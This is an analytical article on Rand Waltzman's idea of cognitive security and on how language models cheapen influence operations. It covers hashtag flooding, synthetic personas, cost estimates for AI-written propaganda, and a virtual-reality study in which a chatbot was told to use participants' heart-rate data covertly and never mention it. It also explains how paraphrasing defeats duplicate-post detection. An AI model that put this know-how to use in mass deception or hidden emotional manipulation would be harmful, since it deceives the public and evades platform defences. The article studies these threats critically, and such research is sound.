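# Rand Waltzman on generative AI and the automation of influence operations

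## Waltzman's career and his idea of cognitive security

Rand Waltzman is an artificial intelligence researcher who has spent the later part of a forty-year career studying how digital media are used to manipulate people. He twice managed research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and later became deputy chief technology officer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Since 2015 he has argued that governments defend computers and networks but leave the people who use them open to attack. He calls the missing defence cognitive security. Most of his warnings concern social media and, more recently, virtual reality. They are also relevant to generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request) because it can automate many of the tasks involved in large-scale manipulation.

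An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Waltzman has also used a wider military definition that includes gathering tactical information about an opponent. One old method is astroturfing, in which a few actors pose as many independent people so that a cause seems to have grassroots support. Astroturfing needs invented identities, which are called synthetic personas when their profiles, pictures or posts come from AI. Their words usually come from a large language model, a system that can write and converse after training on vast amounts of text. ChatGPT runs on one. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Wilde (2025) writes in *Pyrite or Panic?* that a decade of progress in machine learning has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell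 from real recordings.

### Career and the DARPA programme

Waltzman started in 1983 at Teknowledge, the first commercial AI company according to the biography in the Information Professionals Association's *#100 Rand Waltzman on the Metaverse and Immersive Virtual Reality*. He helped found the association, which brings together people who work on influence and national security. His first period at DARPA, where he worked on AI and image understanding, ended in 1991 and came before his years as a professor, according to the Potomac Institute's *Dr. Rand Waltzman*. He then taught at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, and returned to DARPA for five years, where he ran one programme on detecting insider threats and another on social media. After leaving in 2015, he was acting chief technology officer of Carnegie Mellon University's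 Software Engineering Institute, and then went to RAND. The author's note in his May 2025 essay *Emerging Cognitive Threats* describes him as "now retired - sort of".

Waltzman's interest in machine-made deception may long predate his work on social media. The notes to the MAD Warfare Podcast's *May the Best Story Win w Rand Waltzman* (2025) trace cognitive security to a question he asked in 1985, whether a machine could invent believable lies, but this is a recollection from forty years later. The documentary evidence is stronger from July 14, 2011, when he published DARPA's call for proposals for Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC).

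Waltzman, in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, reprints part of that call. It describes a near miss. Rumours about where a certain person was staying had spread on social media, and people were calling on one another to storm the place. The authorities happened to be watching, put out messages that dispelled the rumour, and averted the attack. Waltzman's worry was the word "happened": the tools of the day, he wrote, relied on luck and crude manual methods. He wanted automated and semi-automated tools with four aims:

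1. to detect and track the spread of ideas, and of deceptive messages and misinformation in particular;
2. to recognise the structure of persuasion campaigns and influence operations across sites and communities;
3. to identify who takes part in a campaign and with what intent, and to measure its effects;
4. to answer the messages of an adversary's operation once the tools had found it.

The original call, DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), put the budget at $42 million over about three years. Waltzman says the programme ended up costing about $50 million over four years, produced more than 200 papers and involved no classified work. DARPA's *SMISC*, the summary on the agency's site, suggested as one possible test bed a closed social network of 2,000 to 5,000 people who had agreed to take part in experiments. Researchers had to certify that they had not gathered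 personal information on Americans in breach of privacy law.

Waltzman identified automated content as a research problem more than a decade before ChatGPT. Under the fourth aim of this agenda, which was to answer an adversary, he listed "automated content generation" alongside bots (accounts run by software). Its place under that aim suggests that he wanted researchers to study automatic writing as a tool for the defending side. DARPA describes the work more cautiously, as characterising the content that bots generate and countering deception with truthful information.

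### Protecting people rather than machines

In September 2015, shortly after leaving DARPA, Waltzman wrote a short brief for the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank. The brief is now online as the Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*. It starts from the Pentagon term "information environment", which covers the people and organisations that handle information as well as the machines. This environment has technical and psychosocial features. Cybersecurity protects the technical side by stopping intruders from stealing data, hijacking computers or overloading servers with junk traffic. Waltzman uses "cognitive security" to mean protecting people from manipulation through the infrastructure, which can happen while the infrastructure works perfectly. In 2011, for instance, junk posts drowned out a Moscow protest's hashtag while Twitter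 kept running.

The argument in the brief rests on two incidents. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions in the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within about five minutes, American shares lost and regained roughly $136 billion in value. Taking over the account was a technical attack, but the damage came from the hackers' understanding of how traders would react. The other incident, in India in September 2013, required no technical skill. Somebody posted a video of a mob beating two men to death, with a caption that called the victims Hindus and the mob Muslim. The killings had not happened in India. It took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed.

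Waltzman calls both cases cognitive hacking. He thinks they worked because the attackers had correctly judged a "cognitive vulnerability", a premise that the audience was ready to accept because it appealed to an existing fear. That seems right, but the cases are weaker evidence of what a false message can do by itself. In the fuller account he gave the US Senate in 2017, a killing had already set Hindus and Muslims fighting before the video appeared, so it is unknown how much of the violence the video caused. The hackers who moved the stock market had to hijack the account of an established news agency.

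The Senate testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber Enabled Information Operations* (2019), also distinguishes cognitive security from "social engineering", the computer security term for tricking a person to get into a system, as when a caller persuades an employee to reveal a password. Cognitive security deals with large groups rather than a few individuals, and it treats influence as the attacker's goal rather than a way into a computer. It also aims for formal models and measurement, whereas the study of social engineering has been mostly qualitative.

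Propaganda is as old as the state, but Waltzman argues that it became an urgent problem in the 2010s because the internet "democratized" influence. Messages now cross the world almost instantly, and any person or group can reach a mass audience that would once have been prohibitively expensive to reach. Senders can also measure how individuals and crowds respond, and can hide behind anonymous accounts or even in the design of an interface. In 2017 he added that the technology kept getting cheaper, which let more actors take part. He spoke of a "total democratisation of weapons of mass disruption" in a 2018 interview with Tamlin Magee of the trade publication Techworld.

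Waltzman's argument is about access, but cheap access to an audience does not make the audience believe a message. In his own examples, belief still depended on a trusted name or an existing quarrel. Similarly, generative AI lowers the cost of producing messages but does not by itself give them a trusted source.

He was at least as angry about American rules as about foreign technology. In 2015 he complained that parts of the US government that needed public social media data could not get it, while every adversary could. He told Magee that he had run SMISC in the shadow of Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project to hunt for terrorists by mining data from many agencies, which had alarmed Congress so much that it nearly brought down DARPA. Magee was less sure that the project's end was a loss, given the anger over mass surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks.

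Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a fellow witness at the 2017 hearing, raised a different objection. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that packages for analysing social media were "digital snake oil". He said monitoring tools had missed both the rise of Islamic State and Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and he wanted to start with skilled analysts and then build software around them. Watts did not mention SMISC, but his complaint casts doubt on the hope behind it, that automated tools could find campaigns which people had been finding by luck.

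The Information Professionals Association credits Waltzman with coining the term cognitive security. In its first podcast with him, *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*, which Metacast (2020) dates to September 2020, he compared the threat to a chronic disease that one can manage but not cure. Others now use the term differently. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, recommended an essay by K. Melton that places most "cognitive exploits" in the fast, automatic interpretation that comes before conscious thought. This is closer to the psychology of perception than to Waltzman's focus on crowds and campaigns.

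### Iraq, March 2006

Waltzman opened his Senate testimony with a story from the Iraq war. A battalion of US Special Forces fought a death squad of Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shia militia. The Americans killed 16 or 17 fighters, captured about as many, destroyed a weapons cache and freed a badly beaten hostage. They set off for their base believing the operation had gone well.

The surviving militiamen then went back, cleaned up the scene and laid their dead on prayer mats to make it look as if the men had died unarmed and at prayer. They photographed the scene with a mobile phone and posted the pictures online with press releases in Arabic and English that accused the Americans of murder. They did all this in less than an hour, before the soldiers had reached their base.

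The battalion had filmed the whole action and could prove the pictures false, but the Army took about three days to answer. Waltzman told the senators in *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman* that three days on the internet might as well be a million years, and that by then the damage was done. Although the opposing force had lost the firefight, its pictures led the Army to open an investigation that kept the battalion out of action for 30 days.

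The gap between one hour and three days is central to Waltzman's story, but he says too little about its cause. The Army already had its evidence on film and spent the three days deciding whether to respond. Waltzman partly concedes this when he describes the US government as paralysed by legal and policy problems. Faster software alone would therefore not have helped the defenders much. The month out of action likewise resulted from the Army's own inquiry. Waltzman gives no figure for how many people in Iraq or America believed the pictures. He also presents the incident as an early case of an enemy watching American reactions in real time and adjusting to them, but the events he describes do not show the militia doing so.

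The case does show how little equipment the trick required. The militia had a phone, an internet connection and somebody who could write in two languages, and it used no AI. A language model could now draft both press releases in seconds, and an image generator could produce the pictures without anyone moving the bodies. Waltzman does not himself extend the case to generative AI, which would have changed the outcome only slightly, because the militia already had a lead of three days and would have saved only part of an hour.

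### What he has written, and what his colleagues wrote

Waltzman's 2015 brief and his October 2015 article for *Time*, which Ave Maria Radio reposted as *The U.S. Is Losing the Social Media War*, deal with social media and American restrictions. His April 2017 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee comes closer to automation. He described how an attacker might divide a population into communities, find the people in each who are most open to a given message, and adjust a story while watching it spread. According to him, technology could already do each of these things continuously and at scale, but applying the psychology of persuasion still took manual work. Fully automating that work, he said, "would be the next stage in technology development". Language models fit this description, though he did not name them and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

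His work on deepfakes, a form of generative AI, came later. The Information Professionals Association's *Is There a Doctor in the House?*, an undated notice from his time as RAND's deputy chief technology officer, connects him with a *Financial Times* commentary on why a digital "A-Team" cannot be relied on to fight deepfakes, and with two talks on multimedia disinformation. By about 2022 his attention had moved to virtual reality. The metaverse podcast cited above for his biography dates from about that year, judging by its episode number, and also covers sensors and affective computing, the design of machines that read and respond to human emotion.

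Waltzman's December 2024 essay, *A New Age of Deception in Warfare*, in Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues' *Defense Dossier* (2024), is about how an enemy might fool military AI, for example with cheap drones that imitate the radar signature of missiles. It mentions programs that generate human-like text once, as possible targets of manipulation. Sophia R. Turing wrote the article on AI and disinformation in the same issue. In November 2024, Waltzman recorded the Information Professionals Association's *#208 Rand Waltzman on Disinformation 101*, about his series of that name. His May 2025 essay returns to virtual reality and emotional manipulation inside it, and does not discuss language models. In the November 2025 podcast, the hosts mention ChatGPT in their introduction, but the listed topics range from emotion as the real target of influence to the failure of censorship.

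Other people at RAND produced its better-known work on generative AI and propaganda. Helmus wrote its primer on deepfakes, *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022). William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist who began as a linguist, discussed chatbots in RAND's *AI, ChatGPT, and Language as Technology* (2023). He and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who focuses on China, both work on the manipulation of social media. RAND's *ChatGPT Is Creating New Risks for National Security* (2023) called on allied countries to build a joint defence against influence operations that use language models. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which came from outside RAND, drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts to examine how such models might change who runs these campaigns and how those campaigns deceive people.

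Not all RAND writers share Waltzman's alarm. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) discussed a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that deepfakes threaten democracy. It observed that people had been repeating such warnings for years about a danger that always seemed imminent.

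## How automation makes flooding, fake people and fake crowds cheap

Flooding means putting so much junk into a channel that the people who rely on it cannot find what they came for. The junk doesn't have to include a convincing deepfake, or even a convincing sentence. Waltzman calls this a cognitive denial of service, after the attack in which junk traffic overloads a server. His main example comes from Moscow in 2011, long before ChatGPT. He has published little on language models since, and most of the evidence on what they add to flooding, and to the older practice of faking a crowd, comes from other people.

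### Waltzman on machines and deception

His December 2024 essay, in the *Defense Dossier* issue by Triolo and colleagues, describes a flood aimed at a machine. In its fictional opening scenario, a missile defence system uses up its interceptors on drones that imitate missiles, and a real missile gets through. The attacker never breaks into the software. Waltzman compares this to deceiving a person by misleading the senses rather than tampering with the brain. He adds that engineers cannot fully explain how a trained system reaches its conclusions, so they can hardly predict how it will react to an input designed to mislead it. He warns that armies will trust machines that an enemy can fool cheaply. He does not discuss machines that persuade people, but the decoy drones flood a radar roughly as junk posts flood a reader.

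The same issue contains a better demonstration of how easily AI can produce text than anything in the essay. Its article on AI disinformation is credited to Sophia R. Turing, who does not exist. The editors disclosed in a note at the end that two chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o, wrote it by expanding each other's drafts. The chatbots also invented the statistics, including percentages credited to the Pew Research Center and the Brookings Institution.

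Waltzman's LinkedIn series "Disinformation 101" is closer to mass persuasion. The Information Professionals Association lists several of the posts in its notes to the November 2024 podcast, including two tips on cognitive denial of service, one on the need to believe, and one on sowing discord. The titles are addressed to the manipulator, and the notes also list C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior devil coaches a junior one, so the series is probably mock instruction meant to help readers recognise the tricks. None of the titles mentions AI. The notes to his earlier metaverse episode of the association's podcast, The Cognitive Crucible, list the language model GPT-3 next to a "New Age Bullshit Generator" and P. T. Barnum's book on humbugs. He was evidently interested in fluent nonsense, but a reading list is not enough evidence to credit him with a theory of language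 models.

### Jamming a channel

During the Russian election of 2011, protesters planned a demonstration on Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square, using the Twitter tag #Triumfalnaya to find the organisers' instructions. Pro-government forces learned of the plan and used software to post ten junk messages a second under the same tag. Waltzman told the senators that this rate was too low to overload Twitter's servers but high enough to overwhelm the demonstrators and cripple their organising.

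At ten messages a second, if the organisers had posted a new instruction every minute, each one would have sat among 600 junk messages, and a screen showing 20 posts would have replaced its contents every two seconds. People may well have given up, though Waltzman gave the senators no figure for how many did. Unlike propaganda, the junk did not have to attract an audience, because the protesters had already chosen the hashtag as their meeting point.

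The software of 2011 did this fast enough without a language model, but a model would have made the flood harder to remove. A platform can remove identical messages by computing a short fingerprint of each text and deleting every later message with the same fingerprint. If the sender changes a few words, the platform can measure how much vocabulary the messages share and group those above a threshold. Both methods work because independent writers seldom produce messages that similar. Networks of fake accounts have often been caught this way, according to Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, a RAND paper that Waltzman did not work on.

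Language models can remove the trace that copied posts leave by rewording each one. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks and found that it already excelled at writing varied short messages on a single theme with little human help. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT paraphrase real copy-and-paste posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other promoting a conspiracy film about COVID-19. The vocabulary became 44% more varied, while similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. Five programs for detecting AI text averaged between 51% and 64% on the stolen-election posts, where guessing would score 50%.

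Because the paraphrases change the meaning only slightly, a defender's filter that compares meanings, as the researchers' own search for copied posts did, could still group many of them together. But it would also catch real people who hold the same opinion, and during a protest thousands of them may be calling for the same thing.

### What a message costs

The most careful public estimate of the savings comes from Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser starts with a propagandist who pays people to write. A writer who earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour costs *w/L* dollars a post. Musser uses job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an expected cost of about $0.44 a post.

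If a model writes the drafts, the person only has to accept, touch up or reject them. Suppose a reviewer gets through *s* drafts in the time it takes to write one post, a share *p* of the drafts is usable, and each draft costs *c* to generate. A usable post then costs

(*w/(sL)* + *c*) / *p*

because the propagandist pays for 1/*p* drafts for every post that goes out. The generating cost is tiny beside the wage, so the model saves money roughly whenever *s* times *p* is greater than 1. A reviewer who works four times as fast as a writer breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

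Nobody had measured *s* for propagandists, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers with AI assistants and ran the model on 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, the break-even point was 25% usable drafts, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. When 75% of drafts were usable, the cost of a post fell by about two thirds. That would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. AI companies that detect and ban propagandists can undo only part of this saving, because the propagandists can switch to a slightly worse language model that anyone can download.

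Most of the remaining cost is the reviewers' pay. Musser thought that, with the models of 2023, most campaigns needed review, but he excepted distraction campaigns in a footnote because the quality of a single post does not matter in them. The Moscow flood was a distraction campaign. Neither Musser nor Waltzman calculated the cost of repeating it with 36,000 different messages, but Musser's prices for posts of about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) allow a rough estimate.

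| How the sender produces one hour of posts | Cost per post | Cost of 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | about $15,800 |
| A model drafts and people review (*s* = 6, *p* = 75%, *c* = $0.01) | $0.11 | about $4,000 |
| GPT-4 without review, 2023 price | $0.0024 | about $86 |
| Cohere's model without review, 2023 price | $0.0006 | about $22 |
| GPT-3.5 without review, 2023 price | $0.00008 | about $3 |

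Small models have become cheaper since, so the bill today is probably a few dollars at most. At Musser's rates of output, the sender would need between 1,440 and 7,200 human writers working at once to match the pace.

The falling cost matters more to those who could not pay for the first row of the table than to governments, which could afford any row. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, Schneier recalls that American security officials expected "domestic actors" to join Russia, China and Iran in interfering with the 2024 election, which he attributes to the falling cost. He also says that distribution is the hard part, because a propagandist needs fake accounts to post from and others to push the material into the mainstream. Musser's model leaves those costs out, and Musser concedes that maintaining accounts often costs more than writing. If writing made up a quarter of a campaign's budget,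 cutting its cost by two-thirds would reduce the total by only about 17%.

### Fake people and fake crowds

Unlike jamming, astroturfing fails as soon as people notice that the senders are machines. Marcellino and colleagues expect generative AI to make the greatest difference here. They argue that it improves the message modestly but makes the messenger much more plausible. Early bots posted around the clock, mostly text that people had written for them, and could not hold a conversation. The synthetic persona that Marcellino and colleagues describe talks about last week's game, posts pictures of its dog, gets the jokes, uses local turns of phrase and occasionally mentions politics. A reader who has come to like this persona may give its opinion the weight of a friend's. Thousands of such accounts can make the same opinion seem to come from many unconnected people.

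The number of accounts matters because people treat agreement between independent sources as evidence. Posts from a single source look more like the views of many separate people when their wording varies than when it is identical. Dash and colleagues tested this by showing 1,200 Americans verbatim copies of a false claim, AI paraphrases of it, or unrelated posts. Compared with people who saw unrelated posts, those who saw the paraphrases thought that more people agreed with the claim. Verbatim copies had no statistically clear effect on perceived agreement and, unlike the paraphrases, made people less willing to share the posts.

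This supports the fear less than it first appears to. In a direct comparison, paraphrases and copies did not differ significantly in perceived agreement, and neither raised belief in the claims across the whole sample. In an exploratory analysis, belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans, to whom both campaigns had appealed, than among Democrats. The experiment consisted of one short exposure, and nobody in it had a relationship with the accounts, so it did not test the RAND paper's central idea. Months of contact with friendly personas might have a larger effect.

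Marcellino and colleagues write in their RAND paper that obtaining fake accounts has never been a great hurdle, while Schneier and Musser treat the accounts as the expensive part. They may be thinking of different stages, since registering an account is easy but keeping thousands of them open and getting real people to follow them is harder. Marcellino and colleagues also warn that believable content may fail to resonate, and that a good meme probably still needs human insight.

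### Output and audience in real operations

Before generative AI, an influence operation could reach a large audience without enormous output. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 US election campaign. They reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though researchers still dispute the effect. Doppelganger, a later Russian campaign, had hardly any readers despite its many accounts. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that posts of the campaign's articles drew at most a handful of views each.

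The clearest before-and-after evidence on AI comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, chiefly The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. From that day, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The change is easy to date because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles. According to one note, the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and the American government.

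Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its previous level. The researchers used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down for two months before the switch, and they could not rule out other changes in how it was run. They then had 880 American adults read articles on the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. The earlier articles came from other outlets, so the model had matched existing partisan journalism, which is a higher standard than the work of a St Petersburg troll-farm employee.

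None of this measures how many Americans visited DC Weekly. Its known success came from helping to launder more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of them, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop for these stories. If so, automation supplied the newspaper, but the site reached its audience through a few carefully made lies.

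OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two more recent cases. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It worked through a sham Social Research Center headed by an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know that they worked for Russians, and much of what the centre published was their own research rather than AI text. The operators faked leaked documents with ChatGPT, but they mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

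OpenAI still rated this operation Category 5, higher than any other it has disrupted. Part of the evidence comes from the operators themselves, who said news outlets had picked up their false stories (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). They had reason to exaggerate because they were writing to a superior, but some of the stories did spread far enough to draw official denials.

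The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", comes closer to automated mass production. Its operators published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments in bulk. The comments seem to have attracted little attention, but editors at about a dozen outlets accepted the articles. In the activity OpenAI could see, both campaigns got further by borrowing credibility than by producing large volumes of material. OpenAI sees only the use of its own models, so either group may have produced more elsewhere.

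The analytics company Graphika studied nine state-sponsored or similar campaigns and found that all had increased their use of AI, often using it badly, as NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make AI-generated propaganda or defend against it, and concluded that efficiency matters more than deceptive deepfakes. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) compared six countries with weakened democracies and concluded that use also varies with local politics and money.

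At the 2017 hearing, Clint Watts expressed a preference for skilled analysts over software. This also suggests an objection to fears of automated propaganda, which is that producing more content doesn't necessarily make it good. The DC Weekly case addresses part of that objection, since the operators more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of credibility. But even good content needs readers, and Doppelganger's accounts could not attract them. Automated writing helps most where an operation already has a way to reach an audience, such as through an unwitting researcher, a careless editor or a politician who repeats the story.

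The objection has little force against jamming, because bad content blocks a channel as well as good content does. Cheap text should therefore worry defenders most in Waltzman's Moscow case, provided people depend on a single open channel and cannot quickly switch to another. Doppelganger needed people to read its articles, so its small audience is poor evidence that jamming would fail.

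## Manipulation fitted to each person

Junk posts and fake crowds show everyone the same material. Since 2022 Waltzman has written mostly about personalisation, which means tailoring a message or its presentation to what the sender knows about each recipient. He expects it to be most powerful in virtual reality. Most experiments on AI and personal persuasion, however, have used a chatbot that argues with one person at a time.

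### The candidate who looks like you

In the *Washington Post* article *Facebook misinformation is bad enough. The metaverse will be worse*, Waltzman (2022) imagined a political candidate speaking to millions of people in the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Meta and other companies were building. The system blends some of each viewer's own features into the candidate's face, which makes that viewer like the candidate more. The change is too subtle to notice, so the viewers all think they are watching the same candidate.

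Waltzman called this the "mass customization" of influence. The term comes from manufacturing, where it means producing goods in bulk while fitting them to each buyer. A speaker at a rally gives the whole crowd the same performance, while a canvasser can adapt to the person at the door but meets only a few people a day. The virtual candidate can reach many people at once and adapt to each of them, which Waltzman thinks nobody has been able to do before. One weakness he does not discuss is that two viewers who compared recordings might well see the difference.

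The idea rests on experiments by Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), reported in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*. In three studies over three years, they blended politicians' photographs with those of more than 1,000 American voters. They compared the influence of a similar face with the influence of party, policy, gender and familiarity. One study used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who ran for governor of Florida in 2006, and another used George Bush and John Kerry. The last used possible 2008 presidential candidates, some famous, like Hillary Clinton, and others much less so.

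The blend worked on voters who did not know the candidates well, or who did not fully share their party and positions. None of the people it swayed could tell they were looking at a blend. In Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a political scientist commenting on the paper found the results interesting but took them as evidence that a candidate's appearance can do little to decide an election.

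Waltzman is therefore right that people missed the manipulation, and he says they missed it even when 40% of the participant's features went into the candidate's face. But his account of the effect grew stronger over time. In 2022 he wrote that the blend made people rate an "unfamiliar" politician more favourably. In his May 2025 essay he dropped the word "unfamiliar" and added that one experiment produced a 20% shift in voting. He does not identify the experiment or explain whether he means 20 percentage points. In its own summary, the Stanford group said only that voters base their decisions "partly" on facial similarity. A candidate who can draw an audience of millions is also likely to be familiar to most viewers, and the blend works least well for familiar candidates.

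### From emotion to a feedback loop

The blended face is one example of a broader mechanism that Waltzman describes in the 2025 essay. He argues that people cannot make sensible decisions without emotion, so an attacker who distorts what they feel also distorts what they decide. His evidence that virtual reality can do this comes from psychotherapy, where therapists use virtual scenes to cause fear in patients with phobias, in a controlled way. He infers that the same technique could frighten an audience into accepting rumours or conspiracy theories. The therapy is good evidence that virtual scenes can cause fear, but he offers no experiment showing that this fear leads people to believe rumours.

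Waltzman thinks two features of virtual reality, presence and embodiment, make the emotions stronger. Presence is the feeling of dealing with other people without a device in between. Embodiment is the feeling that one's avatar is one's real body. He connects both to embodied cognition, the theory that reasoning, memory and emotion depend on having a body that senses and moves. People also send and read signals through gaze, gesture and facial expression, largely without noticing. A virtual world that carries these signals gives a manipulator channels that a social media post lacks. Waltzman imagines an enemy hacking into a virtual meeting place for soldiers and planting two fake comrades whose conversation is designed to spread panic.

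The last part is a feedback loop:

1. Sensors in the headset and other wearable devices measure the user's body. Skin conductance indicates how strongly the user feels something, electrical activity in the facial muscles gives away expressions too brief to fake, eye tracking shows what has caught the user's attention, and brain waves show whether that attention is drifting.
2. Software combines these measurements into a running estimate of the user's emotional state.
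3. The system changes what the user sees or hears so as to have the greatest effect.
4. The sensors pick up the reaction, and the system adjusts again.

The loop would not need a good theory of the person, since it could try different approaches and keep what worked. But it has to measure the right thing, and a fast heartbeat can mean fear, anger or excitement. No sensor on the list measures whether the user believes what the candidate has just said.

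### How much of the loop exists

Waltzman wrote in May 2025 that headsets mostly tracked body movement and that engineers were still adapting eye tracking from other fields. He expected virtual worlds to carry the full range of human communication in two to five years, between May 2027 and May 2030. Parts of the loop already work. HP's Reverb G2 Omnicept headset has a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Wei, Qu and colleagues connected one to a language model and reported the results in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026).

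Their 24 participants each had four six-to-eight-minute conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026. In two of the conversations, it received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. The participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

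Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. After they found out, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance in so small a group. They always found out at the midpoint of the session, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the change. Over the whole session, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, and this effect showed no clear decline after the disclosure.

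These effects are large, but the experiment cannot show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions. Switching on the sensing also switched on the instruction to adapt. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies when the model had both the data and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone, so the data did change the replies. Wei and colleagues did not try giving the chatbot someone else's heartbeat, which would have shown whether the data had to be accurate. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, and this blunter style may be what persuaded people. Participants reported slightly more negative emotion with sensing, but no clear change in positive emotion or arousal.

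The experiment covers a small part of what Waltzman describes. It used two kinds of signal and changed only the chatbot's words, in a bare virtual room with no avatar. A system that combines many signals and reshapes a whole scene for millions of people remains a forecast, and so does its audience. According to *Misinformation in Virtual Reality*, a paper from the Stanford laboratory behind the face-blending studies, Americans bought about 20 million headsets between 2021 and 2023. Meta and ByteDance sold 90% of all headsets in 2022. Anyone who wanted to show each viewer a different version of a candidate would probably need one of a few companies to cooperate, or would have to break into its systems.

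### Personal persuasion without a headset

A chatbot already runs a verbal version of the loop, because it reads each answer before writing the next argument. Waltzman has not made this comparison, but if he is right about tailoring, a language model given information about a person should persuade that person better than one without it.

The most frequently cited result on this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. If someone had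 a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating the human, that chance would be about 64% after debating GPT-4 with the information.

That figure combines the effects of replacing a human with a machine and of supplying personal information. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9%, which chance could explain. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalisation. The original article reported this effect as statistically significant, but in *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected gain is 48.7%, with a 95% interval from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment is consistent with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

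*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats the mistaken reading, although it appeared a month after the correction. It gives 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. On that basis, the study gave personalised arguments to every group that read a persuasive text, so it cannot test whether personalisation is decisive.

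Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a large enough sample to detect a small effect. They assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others using these details and nine demographic and political facts.

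| Change to the AI persuader | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
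| Newer instead of older release of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

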